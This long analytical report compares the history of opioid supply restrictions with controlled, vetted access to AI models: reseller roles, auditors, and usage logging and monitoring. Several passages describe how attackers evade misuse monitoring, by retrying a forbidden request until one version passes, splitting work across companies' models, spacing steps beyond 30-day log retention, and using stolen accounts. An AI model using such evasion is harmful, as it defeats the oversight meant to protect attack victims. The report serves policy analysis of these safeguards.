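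The two groups of states had similar trends beforehand, which supports the result. The size of the effect is harder to believe, because mandates usually reduce prescribing by much less than 43%, and most teenagers who misuse opioids get them from someone else. The survey also asked whether students had ever injected a drug. A student who had done so at 15 would still answer yes at 17 regardless of the law's effect, so the share should fall gradually. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 17% to 66%.

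The survey measured injection of any illegal drug and missed teenagers who had left school. Still, the study helps balance the research on heroin deaths. A mandate could cause a dependent adult to die this year and prevent a teenager from starting, and a count of this year's overdoses would include only the adult.

### Patients who lost treatment

The CDC's 2016 guideline favoured short prescriptions for acute pain and advised doctors to think carefully before raising a chronic pain patient's daily dose to the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine. The guideline was only advice, but by April 2020 at least 33 states had written limits on opioid prescriptions into law, according to HHS, the federal health department.

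A fixed limit is risky for someone who has taken a high dose for years. If a doctor stops the drug suddenly, the patient may go into withdrawal and their pain may return. Tolerance also falls within weeks, so a patient who later goes back to the old dose, or buys pills of unknown strength, can die from an amount they used to tolerate.

The CDC replaced its 2016 guideline in November 2022. It removed the specific dose and day limits from the main recommendations and told doctors, insurers and lawmakers not to treat the new version as an inflexible standard. It also advised against stopping opioids abruptly unless the patient's life was in danger. The agency acknowledged that others' misuse of the 2016 guideline had contributed to untreated pain, severe withdrawal, overdoses and suicidal behaviour, but it did not blame the guideline itself.

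Individual cases show how serious the harm can be. Singer's *After a Crackdown on a Pain Clinic, a Tragic Double Suicide* describes a man who killed himself after his clinic abruptly cut his medication. One death doesn't show how often this happens. The Cato Institute's *Opioid Pain Contracts Turn Doctors into Parole Officers* adds that many patients live in fear of losing treatment over a misread urine test, a missed appointment or a pharmacy problem. Singer and Cato oppose most drug restrictions, but patients who commented on the DEA's 2026 quotas described similar trouble with pharmacies.

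Less dramatic losses are probably more common. *Opioid deprescribing*, a review of policies meant to reduce opioid use, reports that monitoring can strain trust between patients and doctors and leave pain undertreated. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2022) study the "hassle costs" of Kentucky's mandate. A doctor who has to run a search before every prescription may decide that a borderline case isn't worth the trouble. A fall in prescribing caused by this hassle could be good or bad for patients, depending on whether they would have managed with ibuprofen.

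The average effect on treatment may be small. Medical Economics reports a study of chronic pain patients in 13 states that had introduced opioid laws. The share receiving recommended treatments other than opioids changed by less than two percentage points. This weakens the claim that the laws transformed pain care, but it also means patients did not get much more of the treatments that were supposed to replace opioids. Even if the average change was small, some doctors could still have cut a few patients off completely.

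Results from Australia are milder. *Prescription opioid supply‐restricting policies and hospital use by people prescribed opioid medications* examined Victoria, where monitoring became mandatory in 2020, the same year that national rules on subsidised opioids became stricter. Opioid-related emergency visits fell among patients who had been prescribed opioids. Visits related to other substances rose briefly, and hospital admissions did not change. The researchers think a health-focused approach could avoid some of the harm seen in the United States. Victoria's patients may also have had less access to cheap heroin and fentanyl, so the program's design may not fully explain the milder results.

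### Whether tightening did more harm than good

Critics of tighter access can make a serious case. Restrictions cut dependent people off from pills of known strength and left them to buy drugs of unknown strength. The rise in heroin and fentanyl deaths then offset the fall in prescription-opioid deaths, and after the OxyContin change it eventually exceeded that fall. Restrictions also harmed patients in pain in ways that death counts don't include. The Cato Institute calls this the "more restrictions, more deaths" explanation and uses it to argue for legalising opioids.

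The evidence for displacement is strong, particularly after the OxyContin change. The evidence that it cancelled the benefit is good for that change and for monitoring databases over the years studied, but much weaker for pill-mill laws. Some critics also blame the restrictions for the spread of fentanyl. *The opioid mortality epidemic in North America* argues that fentanyl probably spread in direct response to the shrinking supply of pills. The timing fits, but fentanyl is also cheap to make and easy to smuggle, which gave dealers other reasons to sell it. A fentanyl outbreak had also killed people in several states between 2005 and 2007, when pills were still plentiful.

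People first became dependent while pills were easy to get, so none of this supports legalisation. Defenders of controls reply that the mistake was waiting so long. Suppose that 100 people in a county become dependent on pills each year and none recover. When the authorities cut off the supply, one in six of the dependent people moves to heroin. If they act after one year, about 17 people move. If they wait ten years, about 167 do. Either way, the cut-off prevents 100 people a year from becoming dependent afterwards, but the delay means that ten times as many people move to heroin.

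Real controls are never as complete as those in the example, and some people do recover, but the history is similar. *Opioids and Chronic Pain*, a review of the clinical evidence, notes that states acted late against pill mills, and that by 2012 many people were already misusing prescription opioids or addicted to them. It also cites a 2007 study of people entering addiction treatment, where 78% of those who had used OxyContin said that no one had prescribed it to them for a medical reason. Earlier action against diversion might have kept the drug from many of them without taking it from any patient.

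The best evidence for early control is that overdose deaths grew more slowly in the five triplicate-form states. Whether this was due to the forms or to Purdue's weaker marketing there, the comparison suggests that a smaller initial supply prevented later deaths. The fall in prescriptions to new patients and the study of teenagers are consistent with this, though neither measures how many lives were saved.

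A state that acted late could still make treatment easier to get before it cut the supply, and the findings of KC and colleagues suggest that this would have reduced the move to heroin. According to NBER, introducing a monitoring program did not by itself make people more likely to seek or receive addiction treatment, so many of those who lost a prescription got nothing in its place.

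## Intermediaries in controlled access to AI models

An AI developer that keeps its model's weights private still has to decide who may use the model, and it often shares that decision with other companies. Those companies have roughly the same role as wholesalers and pharmacies in the drug supply chain. None of the developers, auditors and critics named below compares AI access with opioid supply, so the argument tested here is this report's own inference from the drug case.

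### How a user reaches a model

The shortest route is an account with the model's developer, which sells access without an intermediary. A person signs up for ChatGPT or Claude, or a programmer pays for an interface that lets software send requests to the model.

Cloud platforms resell models too. A bank that already rents computers from Amazon can use Anthropic's Claude models through a service called Amazon Bedrock. Google and Microsoft run similar services.

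Other companies build products on top of a model. Suppose a small firm sells a tool that checks websites for security holes, and the tool sends each customer's code to Claude through Amazon. The customer and Anthropic may know nothing about each other. Anthropic, Amazon and the small firm all earn money from the request, but only the small firm deals with the customer.

### What vetted users get

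Developers check users more carefully when the work involves cybersecurity or biology, where the same skills can protect or harm people. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos, so approval gets a customer fewer refusals from the same model.

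OpenAI has published an example of the difference for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, which was asked for code to exploit a critical flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. The model refused an ordinary user or offered safer help, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions, but for an approved user it built a vulnerable test server and the code to attack it.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 only about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was opening its cyber tools to a much wider group of verified users. Anthropic has since loosened its approach, extending access to about 150 more organisations and, in October, replacing a single level of cyber access with three tiers, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*.

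An organisation applies to Anthropic once, giving details of itself and the person applying, describing its security work and attesting that it has the security controls its chosen tier requires. Independent researchers can apply as individuals, but Anthropic currently offers them only Defense access. OpenAI's program, now named Daybreak Access, has Blue and Red tiers. OpenAI says its checklist for individuals includes identity verification and hardware security keys, which are physical devices used to log in. The keys make it harder to steal or lend an approved account. OpenAI reviews each request and considers the intended use as well as the applicant's identity.

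These reviews formally require more than the DEA required of most new doctors and pharmacies. But the DEA could rely on state licences. No state board licenses professional security testers, so the developer has to determine for itself whether a four-person security firm is real and competent. Under an earlier version of its instructions, Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days, which is enough time to confirm who an applicant is but probably not to learn how well it supervises its staff.

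### The argument from the opioid case

The history of opioid distribution suggests an argument with five premises:

1. Access depends on an intermediary's judgement about the user.
2. The intermediary earns more when people use more.
3. Misuse mostly harms people outside the sale.
4. The intermediary can see warning signs.
5. Penalties for ignoring those signs are small, late or absent.

If all five conditions are true, intermediaries will probably let through misuse they could have stopped. All five were true of the big drug distributors for most of the 2000s. In AI, whether they are all true varies by company.

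### Whose judgement controls access

Purdue lost control of an OxyContin tablet once it left the factory, but an AI developer can use software to check every request and refuse harmful ones, even from a long-standing customer. Purdue's closest equivalent was the crush-resistant tablet, which was harder to snort no matter which doctor had prescribed it.

This is the best objection to the comparison, though it is weaker in the cases that matter most. A safeguard can check what a request says but not the purpose behind it, and a request to exploit the React flaw looks the same whoever sends it. OpenAI deals with this by checking who the user is. The model then refuses fewer requests from approved users, so a mistaken approval can do more harm.

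Some of that judgement then passes to the customer. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that an approved organisation receives a grant and must assign it to groups of its own people. If Anthropic approves a consultancy with 300 security testers, the consultancy's administrator decides which of them should have access. Similarly, staff doctors at American hospitals can prescribe under the hospital's DEA registration. The first premise therefore holds quite well inside approved organisations, but hardly at all for someone with an ordinary direct account.

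Cloud platforms are intermediaries between AI developers and customers. Under Anthropic's earlier instructions, customers who bought Claude through Microsoft could apply for the cyber program, but Amazon's and Google's customers could not. Microsoft's customers applied by sending Anthropic their Microsoft account numbers, so Anthropic decided whom to approve even though Microsoft made the sale, as if Purdue had approved each pharmacy's customers. Anthropic has since made the program available through linked cloud accounts and third-party platforms.

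Developers can also withdraw access quickly. In June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because it feared people could get around the safeguards. Anthropic then disabled both models worldwide, according to Fortune (2026). By contrast, the DEA took almost four years to get from inspecting McKesson's Colorado warehouse to an agreement that suspended its sales.

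The June shutdown was also indiscriminate. American users lost the models along with everyone else, probably because Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals. The Commerce Department took two weeks to allow the release of Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, and its letter mentioned no change for Fable 5. A company that knows little about its users can only cut off everyone or no one, and cutting off everyone hurts many innocent people.

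### Who earns from heavier use

Developers charge for most business use by the token, a word or piece of a word. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens the customer sends and $40 per million the model produces. A security firm that sends 500 million tokens a month and gets back 100 million pays $8,000. If it doubles its use, it pays $16,000, whatever it uses the model for. The developer therefore has a financial interest in greater use, as does a cloud platform that takes a share of the bill.

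The premise often fails for companies that build products. Suppose the website-checking firm charges each customer a flat $30 a month and pays for the tokens itself. A typical customer costs it $5. A customer who runs the tool all night against hundreds of strangers' websites costs it $200, so the firm wants to drop that customer even if it doesn't care about the strangers. At American Pain, by contrast, every extra patient brought Cadet another $75. But flat fees give the firm no reason to look for a careful attacker who uses the tool lightly.

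A developer also loses less business by refusing an applicant than a wholesaler lost by refusing a pharmacy. A pharmacy that could not get oxycodone from McKesson might buy its insulin elsewhere too, but an applicant whom Anthropic turns down for Mythos may well still use Fable for everything else.

Anthropic's small initial release of Mythos Preview is some evidence that a developer will give up sales for safety. The company had said that wider access depended on building good enough safeguards. It then released Fable 5 to the public in June at double the price of its Opus models, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. The company may have waited until its safeguards were ready, wanted to start selling, or both. The test would be whether a developer holds back a model when its safeguards are not ready and a rival is already on the market.

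Competition could weaken vetting even if each company is sincere, because applicants rejected by one developer can try another, just as patients refused opioids by one doctor could go to another. Drug distributors eventually had to tell a shared clearinghouse which pharmacies they had dropped, and AI developers could report rejected applicants in a similar way. They would need a way for applicants to correct mistakes, since a security researcher wrongly refused by one company could otherwise lose access everywhere.

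### Who bears the harm

The third premise is plainly true when a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, because the hospital and its patients suffer and had no part in the sale. The damage could also come fast. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known Windows flaw. Many organisations take days or weeks to install a security update, so an attacker with that ability would have many targets.

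Developers have some incentive to prevent misuse because their reputations are at stake. Few Americans could have named their pharmacy's wholesaler in 2008, but a large attack carried out with Claude would be widely reported, and Anthropic's business customers would notice. Reputation protects the public much less further down the chain. If the attacker used the small firm's website tool, the headlines would probably still be about Claude, and the firm could close and reopen under a new name.

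Reputation deters misconduct only when people find out about it. Purdue was well known, but its affiliate still marketed OxyContin misleadingly for years.

### What intermediaries can see

AI companies can in some ways see their customers better than drug distributors could. A wholesaler knew how many tablets a pharmacy bought but never met the patients. A model's developer can often examine the requests, and a cloud platform can see who pays for an account and how suddenly its use has grown. The company that built the product using the model may know the most about individual users, but it is likely to have the fewest people to look into anything odd.

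Microsoft's legal action in 2025 shows that a platform can act on such signs. The company sued a group that it accused of using stolen customer credentials to get into its AI service, bypassing the safeguards and selling the access to others. The case is evidence that unauthorised resale happens and that intermediaries do not always ignore it. But it resembles a burglary at a drug warehouse more than a pill mill, because Microsoft was a victim and had every reason to sue. The opioid argument concerns how a company responds to suspicious customers who are paying it.

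An attacker can also split the work among several companies' models. He might ask one to find a flaw, a second to write the code that exploits it, and a third to disguise the result. Each company would see a fairly ordinary programming task. Wholesalers had the same problem with pharmacies that bought from several suppliers, but the DEA held all the records, and no agency holds equivalent records for AI.

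### What happens to a careless intermediary

American law does not require a licence to resell access to a model, so regulators have no licence to revoke. California and the European Union have passed safety laws under which developers of the most capable models can be fined. Neither law was designed to make cloud platforms check their customers' purposes.

The main federal initiative is voluntary. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

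The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026) reported that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although the head of Microsoft and Amazon's founder were at the lunch where the others agreed to it. Both companies sell other developers' models through their clouds. Of the three big cloud sellers, only Google has made even this promise. Little can be inferred from the other two not signing, since either company may have had other objections.

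The premise that penalties are weak is much less convincing for the developers themselves. The June order took two of Anthropic's most advanced products off the market within days of Fable 5's release, which would get a company's attention faster than most fines. But the order came from a fear about safeguards and followed no published rule, so a developer could not have known in advance how careful to be. A company that wants to avoid such an order has good reason to be cautious in general but little guidance about which customers to refuse.

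A developer can punish a lax reseller by ending its contract, without going to court. That threat should work well on the small firm with the website tool. It is less believable against Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells its models.

### Copies, substitutes and dependence

Even a strict gatekeeper may only send people to other sources, as the rise in heroin deaths showed. This problem is worse for AI than for opioids in some ways and less serious in others.

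AI models do not create physical dependence the way opioids do, so suddenly cutting off access does not send anyone into withdrawal. A man who is refused help with a break-in may be annoyed, but unlike the roofer who ran out of oxycodone, he can wait, and he may give up. Refusals can still do harm. A volunteer who maintains free software and can't get help testing it may leave a security flaw that someone else finds first.

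A model's output can be copied, whereas a bottle of 90 tablets runs out. If one approved user leaks a working exploit, thousands of people can have it by the evening, and closing his account does not take it back. This makes a single lenient gatekeeper more dangerous than a single lenient doctor. An exploit does stop working on each computer once the owner installs the fix, which limits the harm, but no such fix exists for pills or harmful biological knowledge.

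The other source is open-weight models, which an attacker can run without anyone's approval. If open models were already as good as Mythos at this work, vetting Mythos users would achieve very little. If they are a year behind, vetting gives defenders a year to find and repair the worst flaws. The value of refusing people therefore depends on how far open models lag behind Mythos, and that gap may shrink. By contrast, the case for refusing a bad oxycodone prescription was about as good in 2012 as in 2002.

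### Which roles match

| AI role | Closest role in the drug chain | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Manufacturer | It can refuse each use after the sale, and it also does the vetting |
| Cloud platform | Wholesale distributor | It needs no licence and has no legal duty to report suspicious customers |
| Company that builds a product | Pharmacy | It may earn less from heavy users, and no professional duty binds its staff |
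| Administrator of an approved organisation | Hospital that lets staff use its registration | Its staff need no professional licence |
| No equivalent | Prescriber | No independent professional certifies that a user needs the model |

Cloud platforms most closely resemble drug distributors. There are only a few large ones, and each can compare thousands of customers. These features made distributors fit Kraakman's conditions for gatekeeper liability better than doctors did. However, access to AI models has no equivalent of the prescriber. A pharmacist can phone the doctor about a prescription, but someone reviewing an application for Mythos or Daybreak must rely mainly on the applicant's own description of the work.

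### Proposals for identity checks

The idea of controlling access in this way is older than the current programs. In 2022 Toby Shevlane argued for "structured access," in which developers let people use a model through a controlled interface instead of publishing its weights. A year later Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed borrowing the "know your customer" rule from banking. Companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power would have to verify their customers' identities and report risky customers to the government. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs.

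The computing proposals targeted people who train powerful models. They would do little about someone who misuses an existing model, because sending it a few thousand requests takes far less computing power than training one. The vetted programs of 2026 do address such misuse, but the developers designed them and can change them at will.

A legal duty on resellers would go further, and the opioid case suggests how to write one. A rule that resellers must "prevent misuse" would be as hard to enforce as the legitimate-purpose test for prescriptions. Barring resellers from offering the less restricted version of a model to unidentified customers would be more like Florida's ban on pain clinics dispensing pills, because an inspector could check a sample of accounts against a list.

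Such a rule would still have drawbacks. Large companies can produce paperwork easily, but a talented teenager who finds flaws as a hobby cannot, and neither can a researcher in a country whose documents the verification service doesn't accept. The rule would also do nothing about a customer with bad intentions who has been identified, as Cadet's patients were, with names and files.

### The outside auditors

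The accord also says that each company should have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether its safety controls work, and that a committee of independent board members should receive the results. In December the six firms agreed that by the end of 2026 each would set up its own safety team and "hire an external auditor", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum internal standards are due a month later. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

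The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Anthropic already has such an arrangement. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the company announced it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and admitted in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. The admission is to Anthropic's credit, but the conflict of interest remains, because an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee does not depend on the findings.

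Auditors have complained about the lack of rules too. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion article, argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. If one firm quotes for 3,000 hours, another quotes for 500, and both reports would satisfy the accord, a company that only wants the report will choose the second. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells these assessments and, like other established auditors, could profit from stricter rules. Their reasoning about price is still sound, and something similar happened when patients could shop for a lenient doctor.

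The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for evaluator independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage. A company may not invite back an evaluator who writes a harsh report. Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an invented family of toys and is plainly hostile to the project, so his essay is better evidence that the rules have gaps than that any evaluator has given in to pressure.

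His point about access also shows the limits of pooled funding. If the six companies paid into one fund and an independent body assigned the auditors, no auditor would depend on a single company for income. But an auditor would still need the company to open its systems, and a company that disliked the last report could delay. The body that assigns auditors would need the power to require prompt access.

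Who reads the report may matter as much as who pays for it. Cardinal Health's consultant gave the company blunt advice about suspicious orders in 2008, but the public saw his report only years later. Under the accord, the auditors' findings go to a committee of the developer's own board. The accord also mainly covers the models and the developers' internal controls, so an auditor could follow it fully without checking how a cloud platform, or an approved customer's administrator, decides who gets access.

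## Usage logging in controlled access to AI models

An outside auditor can check how an AI company treats suspicious users only if someone has kept a record of what those users did. AI companies can keep much more revealing records than drug distributors could. H.D. Smith's file on Sav-Rite showed how many pills the pharmacy had bought, but not what happened to them. A log of AI use can contain the full text of each request and answer.

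### What a log contains

OpenAI creates abuse monitoring logs when customers send requests through its programming interface. These logs may contain the customer's prompts, the model's responses and the results of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as possible malware. The company also holds account details, billing information and usage statistics.

If an account sends 400 requests in one night, an investigator would learn very little from that number alone, as with a pill count, because a programmer with a deadline might send just as many. The full text of the requests would show whether the user asked for help with a tax spreadsheet or with breaking into a hospital's payroll system, though it might not reveal the user's purpose.

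Logging means only storing these records. Monitoring means having software or a person examine the requests, and acting means refusing a request, closing an account or telling someone else. A company can log without monitoring, much as the DEA filed suspicious-order reports that nobody read. It can also monitor without logging, if a classifier checks each request as it arrives and the company deletes the text afterward.

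A case in Canada shows why the difference between monitoring and acting matters. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account, more than seven months before its user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). Fortune (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police and decided against it because the activity did not meet the company's criteria for an imminent threat. OpenAI had therefore logged and noticed the conversations, but it acted only within its own service. The shooter also had a second account, as eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports.

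The failures of the drug records suggest five tests for an AI log:

1. Is it complete?
2. Is it available in time?
3. Does anyone join it with other suppliers' records?
4. Does someone have a duty to read it?
5. Can that reader act on it?

### Completeness

OpenAI normally keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Approved business customers can instead get zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not store their prompts or responses after processing them. The customer is then responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules.

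Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero-retention agreements. It might know that an account triggered a cybersecurity classifier six times on Tuesday but be unable to read what the user asked.

In June 2026 Anthropic decided that this was too little for its strongest models. *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for a list of models that now includes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The company's main reason, given in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If each version has a 1% chance of working, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success. A classifier that checks each request separately may miss the attack because each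 request can look like no more than an oddly worded question.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that business customers disliked the policy and that Anthropic loosened it in less than three months. Eligible customers may temporarily use the Fable models without data retention while the company introduces a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Most of these customers are probably respectable firms with little wish to attack anyone, but a thief would want their trusted accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen business credentials.

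Even a log that contains every word can fail to identify the user. If the small firm with the website-checking tool sends all its customers' requests through one account, the developer may be able to identify only the firm.

Missing text can also mislead investigators. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave the FBI information about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his son and attacking police officers. The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received only the farmer's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, they could not tell whether he had raised an idea himself or was answering something the model had written.

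### Timeliness

An AI company can check a logged request before the model answers it, whereas ARCOS data could be a year late.

AI companies also delete the records much sooner. An attacker could divide a job into five harmless-looking steps and take one every three weeks. The job would last 12 weeks, but no 30-day period would contain more than two of the steps. OpenAI and Anthropic can keep material longer in some cases, such as during a safety investigation, but that helps only if something looks suspicious before they delete the records of the earlier steps.

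### Records split between companies

When a customer uses a model through a cloud platform, the developer may not see the usage log. Anthropic handles the data when customers buy Claude through Microsoft Foundry, but Amazon handles it on Bedrock, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Google Cloud offers both arrangements, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google.

Amazon's terms also changed within months. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* told customers that Amazon would share their Fable 5 prompts and outputs with Anthropic. By October, the European copy of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* stated that Amazon would store this material and not share it with Anthropic. Amazon's staff may review what its classifiers flag. Microsoft had a similar arrangement for OpenAI's models in 2025. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee,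 told a customer that OpenAI could not access the stored prompts.

Someone who uses Claude directly on Monday and through Bedrock on Tuesday could therefore leave some of the evidence with Anthropic and some with Amazon. Using another company's model on Wednesday would split it further. In its February 2026 misuse report, OpenAI describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's model, and notes that others may switch between models at different stages of their work.

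OpenAI publishes such findings partly to help other companies recognise the same threats, and it shares some information privately with partners. This helps when a finding applies generally, such as a new way of disguising malware. But it is a poor substitute for a joint record, because OpenAI can only tell other companies about activity it has already recognised as misuse. If the evidence is split between companies and each part looks innocent, no company will have anything to report.

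A shared database like the drug distributors' clearinghouse could reveal the pattern, but a database of everyone's AI conversations would be far more sensitive than one of pharmacy orders. Companies could reduce the privacy risk by sharing only narrow details, such as the payment card behind a banned account or the address of a server used in an attack, but they would catch fewer people.

### Who has to read the flags

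By default, Anthropic's review of conversations is automated. A small group of approved employees can read stored conversations through a controlled process, for example when the automated review has flagged possible harm. A tamper-proof log records each time they do.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would move much of this work to the customer. The customer can store the logs in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's software looks for signs of serious misuse. Flags go to the customer's staff, and Anthropic's employees need not review them. This should work well if a thief steals a bank employee's password, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It would work badly if the customer itself were misusing the model. Similarly, the DEA would have learned little about American Pain if it had sent its concerns to the clinic's owner, Christopher George, and left him to investigate.

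OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, gives the developer slightly more independence. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act, but its staff cannot read the conversation unless the customer shares it, so they would have to trust either the software or what the suspect tells them.

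For most misuse, these duties come from company policies and contracts, but American law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material. The company keeps flagged images for manual review even for customers with zero retention. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to the national clearing house in the first half of 2026. Zero retention can therefore have exceptions for especially serious harm when the law requires them.

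### The power to act and the duty to report

An AI company can close an account without a hearing, so it can easily cut off an innocent customer. OpenAI lets banned users appeal.

Closing an account does not stop a person who has other accounts or no longer needs the model. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) states that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that the company did not disclose how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

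Governments have begun to require reports too, but mainly about serious incidents. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The law focuses on catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California Assembly describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Most of the fraud and threats that appear in AI logs would cause far less harm.

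The public cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and companies may redact trade secrets from the versions lawmakers see. The state's first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences the reports will have. The DEA had a similar problem with files that went unread. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI.

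The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and an incident can count as serious if it leads to a single death. Neither law requires a close equivalent of the suspicious-order report, which a distributor must file even if no one has been hurt.

### Why most flags are false

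Even when a company reads every flag, most flags can be false because misuse is rare. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts and people misuse 100 of them. A detector catches 90% of the misused accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 90 misused accounts and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts are misused. The five-prescriber rule for opioid patients was unreliable for the same reason.

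The table shows what happens if the company changes one thing at a time. The human reviewers in the last row confirm 90% of the misused accounts they see and wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent ones. All the figures are invented.

| Approach | Misused accounts found | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Detector that misses nothing | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
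| Detector that wrongly flags only 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Original detector on 20,000 high-risk accounts, 60 of them misused | 54 | 199 | 21% |
| Human review of the original flags | 81 | 100 | 45% |

Catching the last ten misused accounts barely changes the share of flags that are correct, while reducing false alarms raises it much more. Searching only a riskier group, such as users with access to powerful cyber tools, also raises that share, but the company then misses all 40 misused accounts outside that group.

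In the example, human review is effective but slow. Reading the original flags at ten minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours. Real reviewers may also do worse than those in the example, because the wording that caused the software's errors can mislead a person too. Review is even weaker if privacy rules prevent the developer's staff from reading the text.

How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on how it responds to an alarm. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a possible cyber or biology risk, they can send the request to a less capable model. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Many of those users are probably innocent, but a weaker answer does them little harm. A company needs much stronger evidence before it refers someone to the police, because a police visit would harm an innocent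 user far more.

The warning in the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account is obvious in hindsight, but OpenAI's employees presumably also saw many violent conversations from people who never hurt anyone. A lower threshold for reporting users to the police might have led officers to the shooter, but it might also have sent them to many harmless users, such as novelists and angry teenagers.

### The case against keeping logs

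People tell AI models about illnesses, affairs and legal trouble, and businesses give them source code and unpublished financial results. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see some of this material, including privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. A law firm could breach its duty to a client by letting the wrong person read a prompt.

Logging may also discourage useful research. A biologist who studies dangerous viruses might avoid asking a legitimate question because it could look alarming to a reviewer. Doctors who feared a DEA investigation had a similar reason to refuse patients in pain. The effect on AI users is hard to measure because there is no record of the questions people decide not to ask.

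Stored conversations are valuable to thieves, and courts and police can demand them. OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' conversations in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, according to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. It received 146 in the first half of 2026, which is still few for a service with so many users, but nearly twice as many as before. Courts can also override a company's promise to delete conversations. In 2025 a federal court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted.

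Companies sometimes face complaints that they disclose too little. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that when British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, the province's attorney general said the company had refused to give it the shooter's chat history. A company can keep detailed logs that people investigating a death are unable to get.

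Defenders of logging reply that limits on how long and where logs are kept can remove much of the risk. A developer that deletes conversations after 30 days holds about a twelfth as much as one that keeps them for a year. If logs are stored in each customer's own account, a thief who breaks into the developer's systems does not get them all. Both limits address privacy and theft well, but each makes slow or scattered misuse harder to find.

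Software could also report only aggregate patterns to a developer. For example, it could show that requests for help with a certain kind of attack had tripled in a week, without revealing any conversation or account. The developer could then strengthen its safeguards against that attack, but it could not ban the attackers because it would not know who they were. Private Safety Processing is less private, because OpenAI needs a signal about a particular customer to enforce its rules.

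Aggregate reports therefore suit ordinary users, most of whom will never do anything dangerous. The case for detailed logs is much stronger for the less restricted cyber and biology tools, where mistakes do more harm and users have agreed to closer checks, but that case still depends on somebody reading the logs.

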